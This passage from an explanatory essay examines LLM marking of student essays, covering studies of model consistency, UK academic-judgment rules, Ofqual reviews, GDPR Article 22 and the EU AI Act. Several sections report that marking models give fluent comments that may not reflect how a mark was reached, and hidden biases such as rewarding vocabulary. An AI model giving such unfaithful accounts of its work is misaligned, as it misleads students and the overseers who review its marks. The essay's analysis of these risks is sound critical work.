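OpRaise had each model mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days, using the setting meant to minimise randomness. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Kay and colleagues used ChatGPT's ordinary web interface, as a student would, and marked 15 essays five times each in new chats. Marks for a single criterion typically varied by about 5 either way. Overall marks were steadier, with a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-5.1 Instant. This is because variations in the seven criteria partly cancelled out, which does little to help a student who wants to dispute the mark for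 one of them.

A consistent mark doesn't necessarily follow the rubric, since software that rewarded long words would reward them every time. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated marks made them more stable, but they were still less accurate than those of a second trained human.

Marks also change when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average mark differed in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. On the student's 20-mark essay, a proportional shift would be more than two and a half marks, enough to turn her 11 into a pass or a bad fail. One provider withdrew a model during the study.

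This research also ages quickly because the models are updated. The newest models in any of these studies are GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, all used by Lin, though Opus 5 only as an extra check. All three already have successors. Lin had no human marks or student essays, so that study can't show whether the newer models it used still bunch their marks or reward vocabulary.

### The reply: a student needs a justification

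Perhaps the student doesn't need to know what caused her mark. In *Beyond explainability* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it. An explanation helps someone understand how a system reached its decision. A justification aims to show that the decision is good, so it must appeal to a standard outside the system, such as a law or, in marking, a rubric. Contesting a decision means arguing from such a standard that the decision is bad.

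In the test described earlier, the university reformatted the student's references. If the software still gave her 2 for referencing when it counted all six sources, then its comment about four sources was unfaithful, and in a sense the miscount didn't lower her mark. But she did cite six sources, which earns another mark under the rubric. Her challenge succeeds however the software produced the mark, because anyone can compare her essay with the criterion.

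The same is true of one physics answer in Yeadon and colleagues' study. The question asked how many yards longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4, and all five models gave an answer of 9.361 zero marks. A student could show that 9.361 rounds to 9.4 without knowing why the models rejected it.

This reply also avoids holding software to a standard that human markers can't meet. A lecturer may form her view of an essay by the second page and find her reasons later. When a student appeals, we ask whether the mark fits the work and the criteria, not how the lecturer arrived at it. A second reader can check an AI's mark the same way by going back to the essay, provided she doesn't simply defer to the AI's paragraph about it.

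The reply therefore restores much of the second premise. The software need not have used the criteria to reach the mark, as long as the university will justify the mark by those criteria and will change the mark if it can't.

### Where a justification isn't enough

The evidence mark is harder to judge. A reviewer who rereads the essay may find that the student's 2 is defensible but that a 3 would have been too. An LLM could write a decent paragraph in support of either. If the university owes her only a justification, the 2 stands. But suppose a vocabulary test showed that the same argument in rarer words would have got a 3. Nothing in the rubric allows vocabulary to decide between the two marks, so she would have a real grievance, but a reviewer could find it only by investigating what caused the mark.

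Now suppose that 200 of 1,000 essays come from students who write in plain English, perhaps because it is their second language. The software gives each of these essays one mark less for evidence than it would give the same argument in richer vocabulary. All 200 students appeal, and a careful reviewer finds each mark defensible and leaves it unchanged. If one in ten of these students would otherwise have had exactly 12, the pass mark, then 20 of them fail because of their vocabulary. To find the bias, someone would have to compare marks across the whole group, or reword a sample of essays and mark them again, because reading any one essay would not show it.

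OpRaise warns that the models' sensitivity to language may put some groups of students at a disadvantage, but gives no results by group. Yeadon and colleagues did find a similar difference, between physics essays written by people and by AI. The human markers, who didn't know which were which, gave the two kinds almost identical averages, 66.2 and 66.4, but the AI markers gave the AI-written essays lower marks under nearly all conditions. The models were responding to something that made no difference to the human markers, and a comment on a single script wouldn't have exposed it.

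A university that knows the cause can also work out which other essays to check. If the software misses references in a particular format, for example, the university can look for every essay that uses that format.

A student with one essay and no access to the software can't run any of these tests, but the university can run them before it releases marks. Sunkavalli found that re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and that calibrating against 30 to 100 human-marked essays was enough to correct most of the error that calibration can remove. A student who suspects a pattern would do better to ask for results like these than for a longer explanation of her own mark, which is unlikely to reveal it.

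## Academic judgment: which challenges universities, exam boards and courts will hear

A student can show that her mark doesn't fit the rubric and still lose, because the people hearing her challenge may refuse to consider that kind of argument. So the case for written criteria needs its fourth premise, that the institution will treat a mismatch between the work and the criterion as a reason to change the mark. In UK universities, the main obstacle is a rule about academic judgment.

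### The rule for universities

Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 defines the complaints that students in England and Wales can take to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). A complaint doesn't qualify "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment". The words "to the extent that" matter because many complaints are only partly about academic judgment. If a student says that her university lost a page of her essay and also underrated the rest, the OIA can still look into the lost page.

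The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* limits academic judgment to matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". It doesn't cover every decision by an academic, though universities sometimes treat it as if it did. Academic judgment normally includes marks, degree classes, the content of a course, and whether feedback is correct or adequate. It doesn't include the facts of a complaint, the fairness of a procedure, how the university communicated with the student, whether there is evidence of bias, or whether an academic gave an opinion outside their field.

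The Court of Appeal had already drawn a similar line in *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000). Joanne Clark, a humanities student, lost her final-year work on *A Streetcar Named Desire* when a computer failed just before the deadline, so she handed in notes copied from a published commentary. The examiners failed her for plagiarism. After an appeals board accepted that she hadn't meant to deceive, the examiners re-marked the paper and gave it 0. A committee of governors decided that 0 wasn't an appropriate academic response, but the university's academic board confirmed the mark. Clark resat her finals and got a third-class degree.

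She sued, arguing at first that the university had misunderstood plagiarism and given her a mark beyond the limits of academic convention. The court would not hear these arguments. Lord Justice Sedley wrote that any court judgment on what mark or class a student deserves would be "jejune and inappropriate", and thought the same might be true of religious or aesthetic questions.

However, the court let Clark rewrite her claim. She now alleged that the academic board had failed to comply with the governors' decision, and that the university had treated a third as the best result she could get. Its regulations said only that a student who resat would "not normally" get more. Judges are well able to decide alleged breaches of contract like these. The two sides then settled, so the court never ruled on whether the university had broken its rules.

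The High Court's *Moroney v Anglo-European College of Chiropractic* (2008) shows how a university can overuse the term "academic judgement". The college expelled Phillip Moroney after he failed four units, and refused to hear his appeal because the examiners had used their academic judgement. During the legal proceedings, he obtained a printout from the morning of the examiners' meeting. It seemed to show a fifth fail, with a mark of 48 for a unit in which the college later told him he got 60. Examiners can use their judgement to decide whether a student with four fails should repeat the year, but whether they had the right marks is a question of fact. The judge agreed that at least some of Moroney's complaints could arguably go to court. He also suggested that a student should normally use the university's own appeals process before suing.

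The OIA is rewriting its rules. The new definition of academic judgment in its draft scheme, published for consultation in May 2026, covers decisions that "can only be made by someone who has the appropriate academic expertise". The consultation has closed, and the OIA's board will consider final proposals later this year (*Scheme Consultation*, 2026). Jim Dickinson, in *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*, thinks the new definition is useful because universities claim academic judgment too readily, but points out that the list of matters a student can still raise has become shorter and harder to find.

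The current guidance lets students complain that an academic has gone beyond her competence. In the draft explanatory note, the OIA treats whether an examiner has the right subject expertise as normally a matter of academic judgment. This change could matter a great deal for AI marking, because a university might argue that the same applies to its choice of marking software, and that only academics can decide whether the software is good enough to mark history essays.

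### Which of the four complaints would succeed?

Here is how the essay student's complaints would probably fare if she took them to the OIA after her university had rejected them:

| Her complaint | Would the OIA consider it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The scores add up to 11, not 10 | Yes | The total is a fact |
| She cited six sources, not four | Yes | The number of sources is a fact, though the mark for referencing is not |
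| Her use of evidence deserves 3, not 2 | No, unless she has evidence of bias or an unfair process | Only an expert can say what the work deserves |
| The six-source rule is unfair | Probably not | The content of a course is normally academic judgment |

Even when the OIA agrees with a student about the facts, it doesn't set a new mark. It could find that the university ignored two of her sources and recommend that the university reconsider her appeal. The university would then decide whether six sources earn her the extra mark she needs. It would find it hard to refuse if the rubric ties marks to the number of sources, but if the rubric says only "good range of sources", an academic could accept the correct count and still give her 2.

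So the fourth premise is most secure for criteria that work as rules, where a student can also most easily prove a mismatch. With a standard such as "uses evidence critically", showing the mismatch takes expertise, which is why the OIA cannot decide the question.

Written criteria do help a little with standards. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the OIA can consider whether feedback is consistent with the published mark scheme. If the comment on her evidence mark criticised her prose style, which her rubric doesn't mention, she could point this out without asking anyone to judge the essay's quality.

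Disputes about examiners' judgment are a small part of the OIA's work. It received a record 4,234 complaints in 2025, and 42% were academic appeals. Most of those appeals were about illness or other personal circumstances, and only a minority challenged academic judgment. Of all the complaints it closed, the OIA found 2% justified and 5% partly justified, and 13% were settled. These figures don't include students who gave up on a complaint about judgment before reaching the OIA because their university told them it wouldn't hear it.

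### Three cases at the OIA

The OIA's *Free speech* (2026), a summary of case CS082602 published in August, concerns a student whose university withdrew them after they failed a core module for the last time. The student complained to the OIA that the markers had departed from the published criteria and penalised the political views in the work. The university had already marked and moderated the work, but asked another academic with relevant expertise to review it. That reviewer found the marking accurate, unbiased and based on the criteria.

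The OIA considered the evidence before rejecting the complaint. It noted that all three markers had found the same problems and that none of their feedback mentioned political ideology. It also called the extra review good practice. A student who alleges that a marker ignored the criteria can therefore expect the OIA to look for evidence, though mainly in what the markers wrote. Comments are weaker evidence when an LLM wrote them, because software that rewarded a wide vocabulary could still produce a comment that discussed only the criteria.

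The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) summarises case CS072506, in which an MBA student complained that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic to be useful. An AI detection tool had suggested that AI wrote part of the feedback. The university denied this and said that its markers worked from a standard template. The OIA thought it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the detector, because such tools can be unreliable. It treated the complaint about feedback quality as a challenge to academic judgment. It also noted that two people had marked the dissertation and that an external examiner, an academic from outside the university who checks its standards, had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

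The student lost on the evidence, so the OIA didn't have to decide what would have followed if the marker had used AI. It did treat whether the marker had used AI as a question of fact that the university had to answer. Most students won't have better evidence than a detector's result, since only the university knows what its markers did.

The OIA's *Academic appeal* (2024) describes a case, CS052401, that a student won. The student had failed a practical healthcare exam and didn't recognise the feedback. For instance, it recorded that they hadn't washed their hands, but they were certain they had. They asked the university to check whether it had mixed up their feedback and mark with someone else's. The university replied that the student was challenging the marker's academic judgment. It also had trouble finding the records because the module leader had left.

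The OIA disagreed that the appeal was about academic judgment. It takes expertise to judge how well a student examined a patient, but not to find out which student the feedback describes. The OIA recommended that the university reconsider the appeal and stop losing feedback when staff leave. Good records are even more important with AI marking, because a university that doesn't keep the file the software read, the prompt it used and the name of the model version may be unable to show a year later that a mark belongs to the right essay.

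### The test for GCSEs and A levels

School exams in England have a different rule. Students can challenge an examiner's academic judgment, but only if it was unreasonable. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance*, which covers AS and A levels, defines a marking error as a mark that an examiner couldn't reasonably have awarded given the student's answer, the mark scheme and the board's procedures. Ofqual says the same approach applies to GCSEs.

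A reviewer works through each question in order:

1. She checks for administrative errors, such as an answer that nobody marked, and corrects them.
2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, she checks that the examiner gave the right one.
3. If the question calls for judgement, she looks first for mistakes that had nothing to do with judgement, and corrects those.
4. She then asks whether the examiner's judgement was unreasonable. If so, she re-marks the answer only as far as necessary to remove the effect. If not, she leaves the mark alone.

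If an exam board were marking the student's essay, the reviewer should correct the miscount of her sources at the third step, even though most of the essay calls for judgement. Her complaint about evidence would fail at the fourth step if 2 and 3 were both reasonable marks. Ofqual tells reviewers not to consider whether the mark a student proposes would be more appropriate.

This protects students who don't ask for a review, though it seems harsh on the student who does. If reviewers replaced one reasonable mark with another, usually higher, students who asked for a review would have an unfair advantage. Fairness to other students also supports Ofqual's expectation that, when a review exposes a failure in the marking process, the board will find out whether it affected anyone else.

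Ofqual's examples of unreasonable judgement include marking which suggests that the examiner had "no rationale" for the marks. A human examiner's marks may give that impression if they look random. An LLM can produce a fluent rationale for any mark, even if that rationale played no part in the marking, so this example would be less useful for challenging an LLM's marks.

Exam boards must also explain their decisions, addressing the concerns the student raised and referring to the mark scheme where appropriate. If a board tells her that she left something out, it must show that the mark scheme required it. Written criteria are valuable here because she can check the reply against them.

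### How often reviews change a grade

The latest figures are for summer 2025, because Ofqual won't publish the 2026 ones until 10 December. They come from Ofqual's annual release on reviews:

| Summer 2025 | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews requested | 389,730 | 103,175 |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 (4.3% of all grades) | 58,830 (6.8%) |
| Grades changed | 58,725 (1.0% of all grades) | 14,150 (1.6%) |
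| Reviewed marks left unchanged | 62.7% | 55.7% |

About one challenged grade in four changed, so challenges can meet the test. Some of the other 99% of all grades may also be wrong. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual’s new exam data reveals about grading errors*, asks how many errors remain in the marks that nobody reviewed. The error rate among those marks is probably lower, since schools choose which marks to query.

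Around 30% of the changed marks went down, but almost no grades fell, probably because schools mostly query marks just below a grade boundary, where losing a mark or two doesn't change the grade. At GCSE, the most commonly challenged grade was a 3, one below the 4 that students often need for further study.

More than two-fifths of the changes were of a single mark. On a question with one mark for each point, you would expect this when a reviewer finds a point that the examiner missed. On an essay, it's harder to see how one mark could make the difference between reasonable and unreasonable marking. Ofqual doesn't report the two kinds of question separately, so the figures can't show whether reviewers sometimes substitute their own preferences for the examiner's.

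The chance of a change also depends heavily on the paper. Reviews changed the mark in 17.3% of cases on AQA's first GCSE English language paper and in 76.2% on its second economics paper, though the economics paper had only 235 reviews. English marking relies heavily on judgement, so reviewers may find fewer errors that they are allowed to correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviews changed about half the marks reviewed on AQA's first A-level philosophy paper, which also calls for judgement. Schools may also query weaker cases in English language because so much depends on getting a grade 4.

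Pupils have some advantages over university students here. Since 2022, exam boards have had to let schools see marked GCSE scripts before the deadline for requesting a review, as Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025) explains. Boards also have only 20 days to complete an ordinary review and 15 for an urgent one, according to Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026). But the board charges a fee if the grade stays the same, whereas the OIA is free to students.

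### American courts and academic decisions

US courts are also reluctant to question academic decisions, although they judge these cases under the constitutional right to due process, which binds public universities. In the US Supreme Court's *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri et al. v. Horowitz* (1978), a medical school had dismissed a student in her final year because of her clinical work. As a form of appeal, it had sent her to work with seven practising doctors. Two thought she should graduate on time, two wanted the school to drop her at once, and three wanted her to stay on probation.

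The Court upheld the dismissal even though the experts disagreed, and held that the school didn't have to give her a formal hearing. It was enough that the school had warned her about its concerns and considered her case carefully. The justices compared the decision to a professor's choice of grade, which requires expert evaluation and isn't suited to courtroom methods. A law review note, *Academic Dismissal of State Medical Student Does Not Require Formal Hearing*, criticized the ruling for obscuring how much procedural protection such students should get.

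In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Court considered the substance of an academic decision. The university had dismissed Scott Ewing after he failed a national medical exam and refused him the second attempt it had given other students. The Court unanimously ruled against him. It said judges may override a genuinely academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted academic norms as to show that those responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment".

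American judges similarly defer to universities on what they teach, which makes a six-source rule harder to dispute in court. *Judicial Deference to Academic Decisions* (2022) cites a Kentucky case in which a student sued his university for breach of contract because it had added required courses, and lost.

Houston's teachers did better against their employer than either medical student did against a university. One reason may be that the teachers wanted to check a software calculation, which doesn't require an expert evaluation of anyone's teaching. An LLM's mark for an essay is harder to classify, because a computer produced it, as in Houston, but courts normally leave judgments about an essay's quality to academics.

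### Does AI marking forfeit the protection?

In *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026), Dickinson argues that universities could lose the protection for academic judgment by letting software mark. He says the protection exists because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute that view, but she can dispute whether anyone formed one, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact that the OIA can examine.

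Suppose the essay student thinks her use of evidence deserves a 3, and the university replies that the 2 is a matter of academic judgment. She asks whose judgment it was and learns that an LLM gave the mark and nobody read her essay. On this argument, the university has no expert opinion to protect.

Universities that are enthusiastic about AI marking face an extra difficulty. They want to say that software can mark essays well without an expert, but also that essay marks are protected from challenge because marking requires an expert's opinion.

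But the argument doesn't show that the OIA could decide whether she deserves 3. The Act excludes complaints about *matters* of academic judgment, and the mark an essay deserves looks like such a matter whether a person or a computer marked it. An adjudicator with no history degree is no better able to mark a history essay when the first marker was a computer.

The student instead gains a procedural complaint, that the university gave her a mark without the expert assessment such marks require. This may also fit some universities' own rules. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment*, for example, allows representations about an exam result when there is evidence that the judgement may be flawed because of "inadequate assessment". The natural remedy is for an expert to mark the essay, and the expert might well give it 2. Even so, a right to that remedy would be a considerable change,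 because a student who merely disagrees with a marker's judgement currently has no right to a fresh one.

### How universities might reply

One reply is that an academic signs off every mark. If a lecturer reads the essay, considers the software's mark and agrees with it, the judgement is hers, just as it would be if a colleague had suggested the mark.

Dickinson doubts that this will happen in practice, partly because of anchoring. He also thinks AI marking produces savings only when the academic doesn't redo the thinking, "which is exactly when it stops being their judgement".

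Ofqual takes a similar view of people who decide exam appeals. They may ask a senior examiner for a report, but if they accept it uncritically, they have in effect delegated the decision to that examiner. This guidance doesn't bind universities, but the principle applies equally to a lecturer who approves AI marks without reading the essays.

His dilemma can be avoided, though, because marking includes writing comments as well as deciding on a mark. If a lecturer spends 15 minutes reading each essay and deciding its mark, and software drafts the comments that would have taken her another five, the university saves about 83 hours on 1,000 essays and an expert still judges every one. The University of Cambridge, describing the OpRaise study, suggests using AI for quality checks, as a "second pair of eyes", while a person always sets the final mark. Adding these checks costs more than human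 marking alone, but it leaves the academic judgment to a person.

A university could also rely on the moderators who compare marks across a course, the external examiners who check its standards, and the board of examiners that approves the results. The OIA gave weight to these safeguards in the MBA student's case, but two people had marked that dissertation. If moderators read one essay in 20, then for 950 out of 1,000 students, no expert has compared the software's mark with the essay. Good results from the other 50 are a reason to trust the software, but they aren't an opinion about any of the 950 essays.

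One could also reply that experts exercised their judgement when they wrote the rubric. This works for multiple-choice tests and the six-source rule, but not for a standard such as "uses evidence critically", which leaves much of the judging to whoever or whatever reads the essay.

Finally, the university could wait for a complaint and then ask an academic to read the essay, as the university in the free speech case did. This may repair most of the damage for the student who complains, if the academic forms her own view rather than just confirming that the software's mark is defensible. It doesn't help classmates who never complain, perhaps because they don't know that software marked their essays.

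### What a ruling would have to decide

*Clark* and the three OIA cases don't settle the matter, because no university in those cases admitted that software had produced the mark. Whoever decides the first such case will have to choose between two readings of "academic judgment". The phrase could describe a type of question, in which case the university is protected whenever a student says she deserves a higher mark, or it could describe something an expert has done, in which case the university must show that an expert did it. The OIA's current definition refers to a matter on which expert opinion is essential, which fits the first reading slightly better. Its draft definition refers to a decision that only "someone" with expertise can make, which gives Dickinson more support. *Ewing* is closer still to the second reading, since the Supreme Court asked whether anyone had exercised professional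 judgment at all.

On the second reading, the ruling would also have to define how much the academic must do. If the university's records show that a lecturer opened the student's essay for 40 seconds before approving all four scores, she could hardly have read it. If she spent ten minutes on it but had already seen the software's marks, the case is much harder to decide, and her account of what she was thinking may be the only evidence. The OIA preferred the marker's account to an AI detector in 2025, but it might not prefer a marker's account to the university's own logs.

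A court would probably begin with the contract. If the university's regulations promise that examiners will mark students' work, leaving the marking to software looks like the kind of breach that *Clark* allows judges to consider. A university could avoid this by changing its regulations to permit AI marking. The OIA could still ask whether the new procedure was fair, and students may have separate rights under data protection law.

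Universities may care most about the remedy. If the student wins and an academic re-marks only her essay, the work takes 20 minutes. But if the fault is that no expert read any of the 1,000 essays, her classmates have the same complaint, and re-marking them all would take the 333 hours that the software was supposed to save.

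## Legal rights and professional standards for automated marking

The OIA can't reopen an academic judgment, but European data protection law has no exception for academic judgment. It applies to marks because a mark is information about an identifiable student, and it includes a right to contest some decisions that software makes. How a student can use this right depends on where she studies. Suppose first that the essay student is at a university in Dublin and got 11 marks out of 20, where the pass mark is 12.

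### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a university has to obey it even if no student objects.

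If an LLM marked the essay and nobody checked the result, the decision was solely automated. Whether it was significant depends on the consequences of failing. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give university admissions as an example of a significant decision, and losing a place in the second year seems just as serious. A fail on a practice essay that doesn't count towards anything wouldn't be significant.

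Three exceptions allow a university to let software decide: if this is necessary for its contract with the student, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the student explicitly consents. The first is hard to use for essays, because universities can mark them without software. Consent must be freely given, and it hardly is if a student who refuses gets no mark, though a university could offer a human marker to anyone who prefers one. A national law could authorise automated marking, but it would have to include its own safeguards.

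When a university relies on contract or consent, Article 22 requires it to at least let the student obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. This goes further than an academic appeal in that someone at the university would have to consider her argument that her use of evidence deserves a 3, even though it is entirely about the quality of her work. But the article sets no deadline and no grounds on which she should win. In Kaminski and Urban's terms, it is a contestation standard, not a contestation rule. A lecturer who rereads the page, weighs her argument and still gives her a 2 has probably complied.

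If none of the exceptions applies, the student can complain that the university wasn't allowed to leave the decision to software, without having to find a mistake in the mark. The remedy would be human marking, as it would be for a complaint that no expert read the essay.

### Whether a lecturer's approval is enough

Most universities will say that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply because a lecturer approves every mark. A 2023 judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes this less certain.

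A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused applicants with poor scores almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried that a different ruling would leave a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA could refuse to explain its score on the grounds that it hadn't made the decision, while the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

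A lecturer who approves an AI first mark without much thought looks rather like the lender relying on SCHUFA's score. If a court applied the judgment this way, the first mark would be the decision, even though the lecturer had approved it.

The university could reasonably reply that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas it both runs the software and decides the mark, so the student always knows whom to ask and there is no gap in protection. It could also reasonably say that the word "solely" would lose most of its meaning if every influential piece of software counted as the decision-maker. But these arguments don't help a university whose lecturers only click "approve". However many organisations are involved, the regulators' guidelines require more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the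 relevant data.

How often lecturers change the software's marks would be useful evidence of whether they judge essays for themselves. A lecturer who changed only 2 marks in 1,000 would surely not be forming her own view, because in the OpRaise study the AI and human markers put fewer than half of the essays in the same degree class. If she changed 200, she would clearly be thinking for herself in general. But that wouldn't prove she had read a particular student's essay, which matters because Article 22 protects people from individual decisions.

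### What an explanation must contain

If Article 22 applies, the student is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian case shows how hard it can be to work out what that means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her this information, but the court responsible for enforcing that ruling had to ask the Court of Justice what exactly the company should provide.

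The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in February 2025. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, explains that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to help her understand the decision and challenge it.

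A good explanation of the student's referencing mark might be that the software compared her uploaded file with the rubric and found four sources, and that six would have earned her a 3. She could then reply with a list of six sources from the file. A page of code or the model's billions of settings would not help her challenge the mark.

It is hard to describe the procedure "actually applied" when an LLM does the marking, because its comments may not reflect how it reached the mark. A university that simply forwards those comments may be describing a procedure the software never followed. Nobody knows yet how much explanation a court would expect. A university can at least state which model and prompt it used, which file the software read and whether a person reviewed the mark. Before telling the student that six sources would have raised her mark, it should rerun the software with her references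 reformatted.

Software suppliers may object that their prompts are trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that the organisation must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't deny access automatically because a trade secret is involved. Under the GDPR, then, a student may never see the whole prompt, but an authority or court independent of the university will. The Houston court's remedy was to drop the policy that relied on a secret method.

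The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions under Article 22. If a lecturer genuinely reviewed the software's mark, the student would therefore lose their firmest right to an account of what the software did, even if that mark influenced the lecturer a good deal.

### Scripts and comments as personal data

A student can ask for her marks and comments, whether a person or an AI produced them. The leading case concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed a professional exam and asked the examining body for his personal data. It refused to give him his script, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed that a script wasn't personal data. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are both personal data, because the answers show what he knows and how he thinks, and the comments express an opinion about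 his performance that may affect his career.

The GDPR also lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, but the court ruled that candidates cannot use this right to correct their answers after the exam. Whether data is accurate depends on its purpose, and a script exists to record what the candidate knew on the day, including any mistakes. The court said a real inaccuracy would arise if someone mixed up two candidates' scripts or lost some of the pages, or if the comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation.

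The student could use the right to correction to have a total of 10 corrected to 11, or to have a missing last page restored. She can also ask the university to correct the false comment that she cited four sources. This wouldn't raise her referencing mark from 2 to 3, but the comment would no longer support the 2, and she could use the corrected comment in her appeal. The right doesn't help with her evidence mark, because that 2 accurately records an opinion, even though she disputes it.

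The court's last example has an odd result when an LLM does the marking. Suppose the software's comment attributes the 2 for evidence to uncritical use of sources, but tests show that her plain vocabulary was the cause. The comment then doesn't accurately record the evaluation, so she seems entitled to a correction. The correction would make the comment more accurate but leave the mark unchanged.

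### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new version would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

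Another change in the proposal would matter more for marking, because it would let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The student would lose her best argument against the contract exception, that universities can mark essays without software. She would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the mark.

A compromise text that circulated among the member states in February appeared to drop the proposal's changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland stopped a later version. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) still warned in July that the package could make automated decisions easier to justify. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize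 Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes what they agreed on personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22.

None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives February 2027 as the expected date for the European Parliament to settle its own position, after which the two sides must negotiate a final text.

### The EU AI Act

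The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their uses, and Annex III lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Essay marking counts as evaluating learning outcomes. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this entry isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it can cover software that produces a first mark for a lecturer to review.

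Some systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only check work that a person has already finished. The Act's preamble mentions software that detects departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern, which is close to the quality-check role that Ofqual considers promising. A supplier that relies on this exemption must still document its reasons and register the system.

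The developers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it should be able to interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. A university that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell students that it uses the system to help decide their marks, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for a student whose appeal goes through several stages.

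A university that builds its own marking process on a general-purpose chatbot may have to meet the developer's obligations as well as its own, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. A department that chooses a chatbot because it seems cheaper than specialist software may not expect these extra obligations.

These duties should improve the marking and help a student discover that software was involved, but they don't entitle her to challenge her mark. Article 86 comes closest, giving people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, which include the right to education.

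Article 86 could help a student whose mark falls outside Article 22 because a lecturer reviewed it, since she wouldn't have to show that the software decided alone. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it entitles her only to an explanation. If she learns that the software miscounted her sources, she still needs an appeals process that will act on the error.

### Whether the right to an explanation is in force

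The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as marking were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. Its second recital, in the opening statement of reasons, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

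The new dates are in the Act's Article 113. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, a compliance company's copy of the amended text, gives a general date of 2 August 2026 and a later one for three sections of Chapter III. For marking software, this produces an odd result:

| Rule | Place in the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III count as high-risk (Article 6) | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 |
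| Systems must allow effective human oversight (Article 14) | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Organisations using them must assign competent overseers, inform people and keep logs (Article 26) | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| People can ask for an explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 already applies, but only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply for another year.

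The right to an explanation under Article 86 may have no effect until the postponed sections apply. If no marking software is legally high-risk before then, the student has nothing to ask about. But one could also argue that the right doesn't depend on those sections, because Article 86 uses Annex III only as a list, and anyone can check whether marking is on it. The EU postponed three sections but not Article 86. The second recital's reasons for the delay also don't fit Article 86 well, since a university doesn't need a technical standard to tell a student what part software played in her mark.

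The dormant reading seems more likely. The exemption for systems without significant risk is also in the postponed part of the Act, so if a listing in Annex III were enough to trigger the right to an explanation, students would have that right for exempt systems now and lose it in December 2027. The legislators can hardly have intended this. The amended Article 113 also refers to systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2)", which suggests that the classification comes from Article 6(2) and not from Annex III itself.

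The dates are settled, but it is still unclear whether Article 86 has any effect between them, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on the question. Even after December 2027, a transitional rule will exempt many systems that were in use before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly. A student who wants an explanation today should ask under the GDPR as well.

The amending law made two other changes that could affect marking. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it. Organisations using high-risk systems may also, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A university could use such data to check whether its software gives lower marks to students of a particular ethnic origin.

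### Automated decisions in the United Kingdom

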